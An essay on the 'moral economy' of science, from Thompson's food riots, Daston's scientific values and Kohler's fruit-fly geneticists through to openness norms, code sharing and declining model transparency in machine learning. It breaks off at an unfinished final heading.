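# The moral economy of science and openness in machine learning

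## What is a moral economy, and how did the term enter the history of science?

Historians and social scientists use the term "moral economy" for the shared values and unwritten rules that govern how members of a group deal with one another. Historians of science apply it to research communities, to describe whom scientists believe, what they expect of their colleagues and what they think they owe them. The English social historian E. P. Thompson made the term well known with a 1971 essay on eighteenth-century food riots. The historian of science Lorraine Daston gave it a different meaning in 1995. Robert Kohler, in a study of fruit-fly geneticists, used it in another sense, for a research community's unwritten rules on access to tools, credit for work and authority over what to study.

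### Setting the price

In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, Thompson (1971) argued against what he called the "spasmodic" view of popular history, in which riots are fully explained by hunger when a bad harvest raises the price of bread. The economic historian W. W. Rostow had even combined unemployment and food prices into a "social tension chart" of unrest. Thompson did not deny that rioters were hungry, but he objected that hunger alone does not determine what people will do.

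Crowds repeatedly "set the price" by stopping waggons, or walking out to mills and farms, and insisting that the owners sell grain at a price the crowd thought fair. In Gloucestershire in 1766, the sheriff reported, rioters "civilly desired" a farmer to thresh his wheat and sell it at market for five shillings a bushel. He promised to, and they left. Elsewhere in the county they sold flour, cheese and bacon at their own prices and generally gave the money to the owners, though the sheriff also recorded violence where people resisted. Lace-workers at Honiton, in Devon, brought the farmers the money and returned their empty sacks. At Oldham in 1800 the crowd rationed each buyer to two pecks.

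These actions rested on a fairly exact idea of what dealers owed consumers. Farmers were supposed to bring their corn to the local market in bulk, not sell it standing in the field or hold it back in the hope of a higher price. At the market, a first bell let the poor buy in small quantities, and larger dealers could buy only after a second. Millers and bakers were considered servants of the community who worked for a fair allowance. In London and other large towns, a regulation called the Assize of Bread tied the price or weight of a loaf to the going price of wheat. Much of this model came from old statutes and from emergency orders issued between 1580 and 1630, under which magistrates inspected barns and sent grain to market. By the eighteenth century the authorities often let the rules lapse, and some crowds said they were enforcing the law because the magistrates would not.

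Thompson called these beliefs about norms, obligations and the proper role of each party in the food trade "the moral economy of the poor". He argued that outrage at violations of them set off riots as often as deprivation did. His best evidence is that people close to starvation destroyed grain, scattering it along the roads or tipping it into rivers to punish a miller or dealer, which is hard to explain by hunger alone. Much of the evidence that the crowds were disciplined comes from sheriffs and magistrates, who had no obvious motive to flatter them. Thompson granted that some people just took the chance to carry off goods without paying.

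Twenty years later, in "The Moral Economy Reviewed", a chapter of *Customs in Common*, Thompson (1991) compared the English riots with famines in which people starved but did not riot. In Bengal in 1943–44, people died on the streets in front of well-stocked food shops. Hunger was worse there than in most English riots, so hunger can't explain the difference. Thompson called riot a "sophisticated pattern of collective behaviour", one that people have to learn.

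In the same chapter, Thompson was uneasy about how his term was being used. Scholars had applied it to weavers' industrial disputes, the peasants of Burma and Vietnam, poor relief, wages and leisure. He liked some of these uses, and was "more than half persuaded" in the case of the Gloucestershire weavers, who belonged to the same communities that had rioted over food. But he asked where the line should fall, since pirates also had strong customs. If values alone were enough, he warned, historians would be "turning up moral economies everywhere". His own usage covered confrontations in the marketplace over access to essential food, within a particular balance of class forces. He also quoted the sociologist Charles Tilly's suggestion that the term makes sense when people claim a good on grounds other than money and third parties will back the claim, but loses its force once it just means custom.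 Thompson did not try to control how others used the term, writing that it had "come of age" and that he was no longer answerable for it.

### Merton's norms and Daston's definition

Historians and sociologists of science already had a vocabulary for scientists' values from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who named four norms in a 1942 essay. Universalism means that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Communism, in Merton's sense, means that findings belong to the whole community, so a discoverer earns recognition but no right to keep the result private. Disinterestedness concerns the institution more than the individual, since scrutiny by peers discourages fraud and self-serving claims whatever a scientist's private motives. Organized skepticism means that scientists should suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and examine claims that other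 institutions would shield.

*The Moral Economy of Science* (Daston, 1995) extends the term further into scientific work itself. It defines a moral economy as a "web of affect-saturated values" that stand in a definite relationship to one another. "Moral" here covers feelings as well as rules, as it did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. "Economy" means an organized system with its own regularities, not money or markets. The values balance and constrain each other, so only some combinations are stable, and activities such as precision measurement help sustain them.

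In a footnote on the essay's first page, Daston thanks two colleagues for pointing out that her usage "diverges significantly" from Thompson's, and concedes that her economies of feeling have little to do with corn markets or price-setting. She keeps his broader idea of a "legitimizing notion", a shared belief that makes people's way of acting seem right to them.

Daston then distinguishes a moral economy, in her sense, from individual psychology and from motivation. Its feelings belong to a group, and apprentices in a science learn them along with ways of seeing and handling things. On motivation, Merton had argued in an earlier study that the wish to glorify God could steer a seventeenth-century Englishman into natural philosophy, as people then called the study of nature. That explains why the man took up the work, but not how he weighed evidence once he was doing it, which is where she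 thinks values matter most.

Daston distinguishes moral economies from ideology. Scholars who unmask ideology in science look for social interests disguised as facts about nature. Daston argues that ideologies moralize nature, while moral economies moralize scientists, mostly through self-discipline and with little open coercion.

Merton's norms involve emotion, as Daston's moral economies do. He called the scientific ethos "affectively toned" and said that scientists internalize it. On Daston's reading, the difference is that Merton treated his norms as permanent once established, because nature itself punishes scientists who flout them, and separated them from science's methods and its stock of knowledge. Moral economies in her sense are created, altered and destroyed by communities, and culture enforces them. They are also "integral to scientific ways of knowing". This last claim is by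 far the most ambitious, and it needs cases to support it because, as Daston herself says, definitions can't establish it.

### Trust, civility and curiosity

Her most detailed example is seventeenth-century empiricism. For Aristotle's followers, experience had meant what happens always or for the most part, which anybody could confirm. Over the century, natural philosophers turned to particular events, recording who saw what, when and where, and published them as short reports in new journals such as the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London. Few readers could check these reports, because experiments needed expensive, unreliable equipment and an event such as a hurricane in Bermuda could not be repeated at will. Yet these men also saw themselves as an international group with a common purpose, and they disapproved of the alchemists' secrecy. They had to rely on testimony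 to make particular facts part of a public science.

Daston draws on the historian Steven Shapin, who argued that natural philosophers trusted gentlemen under codes of honour that made it an affront to doubt a gentleman's report. She adds that an established scientific reputation could earn the same trust. For example, the mathematician Johann Bernoulli reported barometers that glowed, and the Academy of Sciences in Paris tried to reproduce the effect but gave up in frustration. Its secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, then reassured Bernoulli that the academicians trusted his word enough that they would sooner believe nature was changeable than doubt his account. Daston concludes that trust, rather than replicability, made this kind of collaborative science possible.

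I̶t̶ is a striking case, though it carries a little less than she loads onto it.

The academicians did try to replicate the glow, so they evidently cared whether they could. Fontenelle was also soothing an eminent correspondent, so his tactful words may not reflect what the members privately thought. And a good reputation is some evidence that a witness is reliable, which a person might weigh without any code of honour. Still, the case has the structure her argument needs, because a belief about nature conflicted with a belief about a witness, and a social value helped to settle which one gave way.

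Daston uses civility to account for why the early journals are full of monstrous births, rains of blood and armies seen battling in the clouds, and why hardly any of the reports offer an explanation. She argues that the academies wanted to avoid the quarrelsomeness they associated with the universities, and that the worst quarrels were between members with rival theories. A phenomenon that no theory could explain couldn't be used against a rival's theory. In her view, these oddities became the first scientific facts, in the sense of data separate from any inference drawn from them.

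Curiosity motivated inquiry. Augustine and later medieval writers had condemned it as a vice akin to lust, but by the seventeenth century writers compared it to avarice and increasingly admired it. Marin Mersenne likened the inquirer to a miser who takes no account of the treasure already in his coffers. This kind of curiosity favoured novelty, and it could be trained. Robert Hooke advised observers to look at common things as if they were great rarities. The three values also depended on each other, since civility favoured strange facts, and accepting strange facts required unusually generous trust.

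### Do the values make the knowledge?

Daston claims that certain forms of empiricism, quantification and objectivity *require* moral economies. A sceptic could accept all of this history and still say that the values merely accompanied the science. The strange facts are not her best support for the claim, because civility was not the only reason to collect them. She reports that Francis Bacon had urged natural philosophers to gather nature's "errors" as a check on hasty generalization, so it is hard to tell how much civility contributed.

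In discussing quantification, Daston separates precision, meaning clear and definite concepts, from accuracy, meaning fit with the world. In 1699 John Craig calculated that the millennium would arrive in 3150, a very precise result with little claim to accuracy. Such numbers appealed to scattered scholars because everyone understood them the same way, but using them meant losing local detail and personal skill. Nineteenth-century physicists trained in Franz Neumann's seminar at Königsberg prized integrity instead, and this limited what they were willing to assert from their data. They hesitated even to draw a curve through their measurements, since nobody had observed the values in between.

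Lorraine Daston says that objectivity is itself a moral economy, and she describes two nineteenth-century forms of it. "Mechanical" objectivity means suppressing the human urge to interpret and beautify, while "aperspectival" objectivity means removing the quirks of individual observers so that they can share results. The photograph was the emblem of mechanical objectivity. Scientists valued it because no human hand seemed to have interfered with it, even though colour drawings often came closer to what an observer could see. Their preference is difficult to explain by likeness to the object alone, and it affected what they accepted as evidence.

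These examples give good support to the claim that values help determine which evidence, objects and methods scientists choose at particular times. It is harder to show that science requires those values. Daston has no comparison group, such as an academy that pursued the same empiricism without the same manners, and she describes any given moral economy as contingent. The defensible claim is probably that a community needs some shared discipline about whom and what to believe, and that the discipline it happens to have influences its knowledge.

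Published criticism has mostly been about whether Daston's usage still justifies the word "economy". The anthropologist Fassin, in *Moral Economies Revisited*, credits Daston with extending the concept beyond peasants and workers, but objects that she removes the politics that gave Thompson's version its critical force. Frevert (2019), in *Moral Economies*, calls Daston's a "decidedly non-economic view". *Moral Economy* (2016) criticizes both Daston and Fassin for studying morals and no longer studying the economy. Thompson wrote his warning about values on their own before Daston's essay appeared, but it fits her usage closely.

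The historian Stéphane Van Damme reads Daston more favourably in an afterword to the French edition. According to Dufaud (2016), in *Lorraine Daston, L’économie morale des sciences modernes. Jugements, émotions et valeurs*, Van Damme thinks she deliberately refused to describe science in terms of either interests or norms, and he takes the many later borrowings of the concept as a sign that it is fruitful. This answers the charge of carelessness better than it answers Fassin's criticism. Daston's own material has politics in it. She mentions that sex and social standing affected a witness's credibility, and she quotes an Astronomer Royal who wanted "obedient drudges" to do his observing. But she does not ask, as Thompson would have, what those observers thought they were owed.

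Daston writes that moral economies reveal very little about the detailed contents of scientific articles or the institutional framework of science. They help explain why scientists at a given time find some objects worthy of study, trust some kinds of evidence and cultivate certain habits of mind. She also remarks that scientists' attitudes to secrecy have a "checkered history" that calls for study as a moral economy. She only begins that study herself, with the natural philosophers who turned against the privacy of alchemists and then had to decide whom to believe.

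## Why did fruit-fly geneticists give their flies away?

From about 1910, the geneticists around Thomas Hunt Morgan at Columbia University in New York sent their best research material, free of charge, to people who might use it to beat them to a result. Kohler (1994), in *Lords of the Fly*, set out to explain this custom, a year before Daston's essay appeared. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, gave a shorter version of the argument. (*Drosophila* is the fruit fly's scientific name, and the people who work on it call themselves drosophilists.)

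Kohler borrowed the term "moral economy" from Thompson, knowing that Thompson had meant it only for the food rioters he studied. Kohler thought it fitted any kind of production, whether of food, manufactured goods or science, and especially scientists, because they trade more in symbolic rewards than in money. Thompson worried about stretching the term in this way. Still, Kohler stays closer to Thompson than Daston does. Kohler asks who may use a valuable good and on what terms, whereas Daston asks how shared feelings shape what scientists believe.

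### More mutants than anyone could map

Morgan began breeding fruit flies in the hope of setting off a "mutating period", a burst of unusual variation that Hugo de Vries had predicted under intense selection. He had not chosen them for genetics. He found no mutants for about two years, then they began to appear in early 1910, the most famous of them with white eyes. Kohler attributes the timing to the number of flies Morgan bred. Visible mutations turn up in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so a biologist finds them only by breeding flies on a huge scale and looking at each one. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies too, but he saved time by counting pupae and inspected few adults.

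In May 1912 two of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began to map the fly's genes. Paired chromosomes swap segments, and the further apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often a swap separates them. So the mappers could estimate the distance between two genes by counting how many offspring had inherited one without the other. Counting more flies made the estimate more precise, and the group badly wanted precision because many biologists distrusted the method. But larger counts also turned up more mutants. Each mutant had to be mapped with more crosses, and those crosses produced still more mutants. Kohler compares this to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns.

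Morgan sounds overwhelmed in his letters from these years. He complained of "such a deluge" in 1911 and was "head over ears in my flies" at the start of 1912. Both letters are earlier than the mapping project, so the size of the experiments must have caused the problem at first, and mapping then prolonged it. Columbia had over a hundred strains in 1914 and more than three times as many ten years later, according to *Technology in scientific practice*, a study of the geneticist Hermann Muller's work with X-rays.

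The group also standardized the fly. Wild flies from different places gave different results, so critics could say that the new method worked only at Columbia. Over about a decade, Bridges combined chromosomes from many stocks into a "standard" fly that gave clean, repeatable results. A standard is more useful when other laboratories use it, so the group had a reason to send the fly out besides having too many.

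### Access, credit and authority

Kohler discusses access, credit and authority, of which access was the simplest. Anyone in the group could use the shared stocks, the equipment and everyone else's know-how. Members strongly discouraged one another from treating a stock as their own or reserving a problem for themselves, but they also weren't supposed to race a colleague to an exciting result.

The laboratory's rule was to credit whoever first made an idea work in an experiment, rather than whoever had the idea first. Members could use ideas from the laboratory's constant talk without acknowledging them in print. The rule had a practical basis, since everyone could see who had done an experiment but nobody could prove who had first thought of something they had all discussed.

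Muller, another of Morgan's early students, thought the rule cheated him. He was quick to see where an idea led, but he liked ambitious experiments that took years to prepare, so others could finish first. He came to believe that many of the group's best ideas had been his, and that Morgan had made up the rule to deprive him of credit. Kohler doesn't endorse the accusation, and the rule had an obvious enough purpose apart from that. But it did favor people who produced results steadily, and the steadiest were Bridges and Sturtevant, who ran the daily work. Muller also produced important results of his own, and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations.

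Authority was looser than in most laboratories of the time. Morgan left the experiments almost entirely to Sturtevant and Bridges, known as "the boys", and they found projects for students who were officially his. Research topics came from leads in the most recent crosses. But Morgan kept sole control of the grant from the Carnegie Institution, a philanthropic research funder. Jack Schultz, who stayed in the group until 1942, could not remember anyone discussing the virtues of cooperation, which newcomers learned by watching others.

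### Asking for a fly

Outsiders could not learn the customs by watching, and they could do more damage than insiders. Kohler worked out the rules that applied to outsiders from the many letters drosophilists exchanged along with their tubes of flies. His account shows how an ordinary request proceeded from beginning to end.

When a geneticist at another university wrote to ask for a mutant, he said what experiments he planned, and he was expected to be especially frank if the fly group was working on something similar. Bridges mailed him a tube of flies with directions for use and charged nothing. The tube might well contain a mutant that the group was still studying and had not published on. In return, the recipient had to send stocks to any other drosophilist who asked, and he couldn't pay money instead. Only stocks for classroom teaching, where the school had nothing to send back, gradually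 came to be sold for cash. Kohler thinks this exception is the clearest sign that the rest of the system was a moral economy and not a market.

Recipients of flies told donors their plans, so donors could give early warning of any overlap they foresaw. A recipient who had shared his plans could not claim ignorance if he then encroached on the donor's research problem. News of unpublished work also spread through these exchanges faster than through journals.

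Bridges had built flies that carried many marker genes at once, for use in mapping. Anyone who wanted to use a special stock like this was supposed to ask its maker first. Everyone assumed the maker would agree, but when the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without permission, drosophilists wondered whether they could trust him with any more. Kohler attributes the lapse to a beginner's ignorance of etiquette.

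Curt Stern asked for too much when he asked the fly group to leave him a problem that he and they had both started on. Sturtevant answered sharply that nobody had copyright on a problem, and added that the group was doing a state-of-the-art job. Stern dropped the request. By Kohler's account, a researcher could own a problem temporarily, so the request was not absurd. The people who told Stern the rule were also his competitors and the largest suppliers of flies.

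Anyone who abused the system faced an implied threat of being cut off. Kohler knows of no serious abuse, and of no case in which anyone carried out the threat. Perhaps the threat worked extremely well, or perhaps people seldom needed it because there was so little to gain by cheating.

### Was it the abundance?

Kohler mostly favours the second explanation. He thinks the most important cause of the group's customs was the fly itself. There were more good problems than anyone could work on, so geneticists had little to gain by hoarding stocks, and sharing them brought in extra hands. Abundance, he writes, "united virtue with self-interest". Morgan wrote much the same in 1917 to Robert Woodward, his patron at the Carnegie Institution. He said he disliked keeping ideas and material secret until publication, but that perhaps the group could claim no special virtue, since *Drosophila* was "like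 the air we breathe". Morgan had good reason to take credit for generosity when writing to his funder, so his disclaimer deserves some weight.

The earliest exchanges also fit this explanation. In 1911 and 1912, when Morgan was most overwhelmed, he offered biology teachers at small colleges a share of the work. He supplied mutants and advice, and they did experiments when their teaching allowed and could earn a doctorate for them. Kohler thinks the later exchange system grew out of this makeshift arrangement.

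Kohler treats abundance as only one of the reasons. American experimental biologists already admired mutual aid, in part because so many of them wanted to do research and had few resources for it. Morgan spent his summers at the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where teachers with few resources worked beside researchers from the big universities, and he brought his whole group and its flies along. Kohler calls the fly an "amplifier" of values these people already held. Mapping was also a minority method whose users needed converts, and a sceptic who had made it work himself was likely to become one. Students could join Morgan's group knowing that they would still get flies after they left. The group also had no rival of comparable size and talent for almost twenty-five years.

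All these causes were present at once, so one laboratory can't show how much each contributed. Kohler points out that biologists built similar exchange systems around maize, bacteria and the viruses that infect bacteria. These cases add less evidence than they seem to, because many of those biologists were imitating the drosophilists. Naturalists, meanwhile, had swapped specimens for centuries without anything like a breeder reactor.

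His examples of fields that did not share are more informative. He finds secrecy and bitter races where only one person can win, as in the search for a new vitamin, a hormone or the virus behind a disease. George Beadle, a fruit-fly geneticist, moved into vitamin research and was disgusted by what he found. The customs he had learned from other fly geneticists did not help him in a field with different rewards, which suggests that the way a field rewards its members matters more than their training.

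In biotechnology, the other case, Kohler links the decline of free exchange among molecular biologists to the money in the industry, with researchers patenting new tools and university lawyers deciding whether to share them. Yet many of those tools were not scarce, since bacteria copy cloned DNA about as readily as flies breed. Kohler tends not to distinguish having plenty of material from having plenty of problems to work on, and the two cases suggest that the material matters less. People share when the next discovery is worth more to them than exclusive rights to the last one, and a patent can make those rights worth more, however many copies of the tool exist.

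### Flies at four dollars each

The fly community has changed enough since Morgan's day to provide another test. It has more than 2,000 laboratories, according to the *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry*, and many of them order flies from stock centres, public collections that keep strains alive and post them out. The largest, at Bloomington, Indiana, holds roughly 90,000 strains.

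*Living collections*, a history of these centres, shows that keeping flies is expensive. Nobody can yet reliably freeze flies and revive them, so at Bloomington some fifty-five stock keepers, most of them women working part-time, move every stock to fresh food every two weeks. In Morgan's group, Bridges had done much of this work, and Carnegie money had paid for it. Bloomington gave its flies away until the 1990s, when its government funders told it to recover some of the cost. It first asked users for voluntary payments, but too few paid, so it began to charge. Many laboratories still send one another flies for free.

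*Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* (Bilder and Irvine, 2017), written by two recent presidents of the community's governing board, reports that by 2016 the centre was posting 217,000 samples a year, for as little as $4 a stock on average. User fees covered three-quarters of its support. Access has survived very well, at least where flies are easy to import. *Boosting life sciences research in Brazil* blames import difficulties for holding back fly research there. Payment has partly replaced reciprocity, and a researcher who orders from an online catalogue presumably need not explain her plans to a rival.

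Bilder and Irvine cite Kohler for the "fly worker ethos" and repeat his phrase "enlightened self-interest", so his history has become part of how fly researchers describe themselves. Their list of principles, which they trace to Morgan's group, includes the unconstrained sharing of *published* materials, although Morgan's group shared unpublished ones. Kohler returned to *Lords of the Fly* almost thirty years after it came out, in *Lords of the Fly Revisited* (2022).

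### Sequences and worms

DNA sequences are a harder test of the abundance explanation, because copying a sequence takes almost no effort once it is in a database. In *The Experimenter's Museum*, Strasser (2011) studied the 1982 founding of GenBank, the main public collection of sequences, and found that biologists disagreed about who should get credit and who owned the data. As *Big Data Sharing* summarizes his argument, some participants held to a "moral economy of natural history", inherited from eighteenth-century naturalists, and thought that sequences published in journals should be free for all to use. Others held to a "moral economy of experimentation", with a different idea of ownership. Easy copying did not settle the dispute, because somebody had still spent months producing each sequence and wanted something in return.

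*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes another community, the biologists who study the nematode worm *C. elegans*. They also shared results before publication, through workshops and a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Their reasons were mainly practical, since they wanted to check one another's data and avoid duplicating work. Sharing was easier for the founding laboratory in Cambridge, England, whose funding seldom required quick publication, than for researchers elsewhere who needed a doctorate or a permanent job.

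Two of the worm biologists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, then brought the habit of sharing to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed to release new sequences every day. On Kohler's account, sharing should have been difficult there, since he lists genes among the single-winner races and patents could be very lucrative. Daily release was partly meant to counter patenting, because a company would find it much harder to patent a sequence that was already public if nobody yet knew what the gene did. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accommodate the rule to stay in. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some laboratory heads never tried to meet the daily deadline, and that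 Sulston's and Waterston's own laboratories sometimes missed it.

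## Why do machine learning researchers share papers and code, and when do they stop?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples. Its researchers are expected to publish their results and share the code, data or models behind them. This openness norm took shape over about twenty years. An early public fight was over who could read the papers, which became free well before code did.

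### Forty resignations

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, announced their resignations. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signers, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, complained that institutions paid $1,050 a year for full access and individuals $120, and that authors received none of the money. Papers now circulated easily over the internet, so in their view the fees mainly cut the field off from researchers who couldn't pay. They wanted journals to provide access "at a cost that excludes no one".

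The editors who resigned from *Machine Learning* could move to the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, had founded in 2000. Its authors kept their copyright, and volunteers ran it. Kluwer Academic Publishers, which published *Machine Learning*, replied within two weeks in *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001). The company argued that subscriptions paid for services such as copyediting and helped to start new journals. It also said that it posted accepted articles free on the journal's website and encouraged authors to post papers on their own sites. According to a *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reprints in its history, Kluwer had not let authors post papers on their own sites until the editors resigned.

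Some researchers doubted that the new journal would work. Robert Holte, who edited *Machine Learning*, told the *Globe* that famous names on a board were no substitute for a track record. Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, thought that editors with no page limit would be too tempted to accept papers. But JMLR ranked first of 74 AI journals in the citation listing for 2002, so the prestige seems to have moved with the editors. The people who led the revolt also lost little by it, since they had never earned anything from the subscriptions.

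By 2018 free access was the norm in machine learning, and researchers were defending it. *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reported that more than 2,500 people had pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new subscription journal in a field where "virtually all" outlets were open. The number soon reached about 3,000, according to *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018). The signers objected to journals that charge authors as well as those that charge readers. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, noted that people from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM had signed, but nobody from Apple. Boycotting a journal is easy when there are plenty of free ones, but the list shows that the norm reached well into company laboratories.

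### Code came later

Six years after the resignations, researchers still mostly kept their programs to themselves. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007), in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, complained that this left the field with software that was hard to use and combine. Two of the sixteen authors, Bernhard Schölkopf and Robert Williamson, had signed the 2001 letter. Sonnenburg and colleagues proposed better incentives, including a place to publish peer-reviewed software with a short article attached, and JMLR started a section for it. Programmers could then get credit for their code through publications, which the field already rewarded.

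*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes how the norms worked by about 2020. He borrows the idea of a knowledge-control regime from Stephen Hilgartner, who had studied the Human Genome Project. Such a regime is a formal or informal arrangement that sets who may do what with a piece of knowledge, such as a patent or a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane held 42 interviews with 37 people in universities and companies, and followed researchers' arguments on Twitter. He found many of his interviewees by emailing people who had published conference papers. Most of those he emailed never replied, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in AI risk or in publishing. Several interviewees seemed to take him for a kind of journalist and defended the existing system. So although the interviews are good evidence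 of the reasons researchers give, they don't reliably show how many researchers hold them.

The main regime he describes is the conference paper. A team changes how a model is built or trained, tests it on standard tasks, compares its scores with those of similar models, and writes up the work in about eight pages. Reviewers for a conference such as NeurIPS, the most prestigious in the field, judge the paper on scientific merit. The authors often post it at the same time on arXiv, a free online server for preprints, which are papers that need not have passed peer review. Once the paper is public, nobody owns the ideas. The authors can insist on a citation but can't stop anyone from using the work, which is very close to what Merton meant by communism.

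The norms for sharing code are less formal. Authors upload it to a public site such as GitHub, and reviewers view papers that link to it more favorably. NeurIPS's 2021 policy called this "best practice" but did not require it. If a model is too expensive for others to retrain, colleagues generally expect its authors to release the weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model. They also expect authors to release new datasets.

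In practice, machine learning is less open than this. Google and Facebook researchers published work based on in-house datasets that they did not share, such as Google's labelled image collection, JFT-300M. Even when researchers release complete code, running it can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, quote a review which found that many models that companies advertise as open source rely on undocumented data, and that few come with careful scientific documentation.

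Osborne and colleagues also counted 348,181 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. More than 70% had no downloads, and 1% of the models accounted for 99% of all downloads. These counts don't measure what proportion of their work researchers share, because work they hold back never appears on the site.

### Publishing and letting go

When Shevlane asked researchers why openness matters, they usually said that it lets other scientists check their work and build on it. They tended to regard use of the technology outside science as a welcome bonus. Publishing also helps researchers' careers. Employers advertise for candidates with first-author papers at the big conferences, and company laboratories, like universities, sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. Google had 178 papers at NeurIPS 2020, more than any university.

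Shevlane's more original finding is that openness also helps researchers disown what others do with their work. Someone who posts a model online can remain ignorant of who uses it, whereas selling the same model to a government would soon raise questions about what the government wanted it for. Publishing in short papers adds to the effect, because an AI system draws on thousands of small contributions and no single one looks responsible for the result.

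One of Shevlane's interviewees, a senior researcher at a large company laboratory, could not imagine training a model that would do more harm than good, because knowledge is "a net positive". Another said that misuse was a policy problem, which researchers could do nothing about. A doctoral student in Canada expected his own work to be "pretty harmful" and carried on because somebody else would do it if he didn't. Shevlane asked a few researchers how much AI research could be even remotely relevant to surveillance. One said probably all of it, and another said probably over half.

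The senior researcher's answer depends on counting a trained model as knowledge. Shevlane objects that a model is also a working machine, and one that its makers generally can't explain. A shared value seems to affect what researchers count as knowledge here, which is close to Daston's subject, though this is an interpretation and not Shevlane's own reading. Shevlane thinks the system of papers separates research from its uses, whatever an individual author intends. His argument doesn't require that people publish to escape responsibility, and he doesn't show that they do.

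NeurIPS tried to narrow that separation in 2020. People on Twitter had attacked papers from the previous year's conference, including one that generated a picture of a speaker's face from a voice recording. The organisers let reviewers flag papers for a second review by ethics experts, and they required authors to add a statement about their work's broader impact. The conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers. Thirteen went to ethical review, and the organisers rejected four of those on ethical grounds. They sent only papers that were already likely to be accepted, so more than thirteen submissions probably raised ethical concerns.

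Many researchers disliked the impact statements. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one said in a survey that Shevlane quotes. Others argued that a single theoretical paper has no particular effect on society. Shevlane thinks this objection had some merit, because it follows from how the field divides up its work. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a question on a checklist. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers, rejected one paper and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes. They described the process as educational. Shevlane concludes that the reviews mainly influence how authors write about harm. They were unlikely to stop a technology from spreading, because authors often post their papers on arXiv anyway.

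### Flies and files

Comparing these habits with the fly group's, using Kohler's sense of a moral economy, is an interpretation and not one of Shevlane's findings. The two communities differ most in access. A geneticist who asked for a fly explained his plans and owed stocks in return, and in principle the others could cut him off. Someone who downloads a public model owes nothing and doesn't have to tell the authors what it is for, and they can't take it back. People who work together still reciprocate. Osborne and colleagues studied about 100,000 developers on Hugging Face and found that 89% collaborated with nobody, while the rest returned one another's contributions at a high rate.

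Morgan's fly group mailed out mutants before publishing on them. Machine learning researchers usually upload a finished project with the paper, once they have secured the credit. Shevlane reports that company laboratories regularly use non-disclosure agreements to protect work they will soon publish. This is less generous than the fly group's custom, as one would expect in a field where researchers compete for priority.

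Authority is looser still, because researchers are spread across many universities and companies that have no obligations to one another, and nobody can order the others to release a model or hold one back. Some have leverage through their computing power. "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer," one of Shevlane's interviewees told him. Morgan's control of the Carnegie grant is a rough parallel, except that his students could take flies with them when they left.

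Kohler attributed the fly group's generosity to abundance. Code is even more abundant than flies because it can be copied freely, but an abundance of problems probably matters more. Almost any change to a model can yield a paper, so a researcher who gives away last year's code still has plenty to do. Ease of copying can't fully explain sharing, since code was just as easy to copy in 2007, when researchers mostly kept it to themselves. The race for priority even encourages some sharing, because posting a preprint is a quick way to claim a result.

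The argument works less well for large models, which are cheap to copy and very expensive to make. In 2019, researchers at Salesforce estimated that training GPT-2, a language model from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, had cost $250,000. They estimated that adapting BERT, a comparable model that Google had released, to a new task cost $3. Whoever releases a model's weights gives away most of that difference. For GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, the computing cost an estimated $5 million. By then OpenAI had become a for-profit company, and it made GPT-3 its first product. Customers could send text to the model and get text back, but they could not download it. OpenAI also had safety reasons for controlling access, but a company without them would have had much the same commercial reason to keep the weights.

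### What companies stopped telling

Shevlane could only guess why technology companies had let their laboratories behave so much like university departments. One of his guesses was that they were waiting for AI to become more valuable and would then become less academic. Later evidence fits this guess fairly well.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about the data and computing power used in training. Stanford University (2025) describes thirteen companies in three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM scoring highest. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size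 and components.

The drop in the average somewhat overstates the change, or at least obscures it, because the 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell for companies that were already in the index. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new questions may account for part of that, but such large falls suggest that these companies did become more secretive.

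Meta and Mistral had both become known partly for releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and training data are public. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that a company can release a model's weights without being open about how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also release weights, were among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

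### Who gives weights away?

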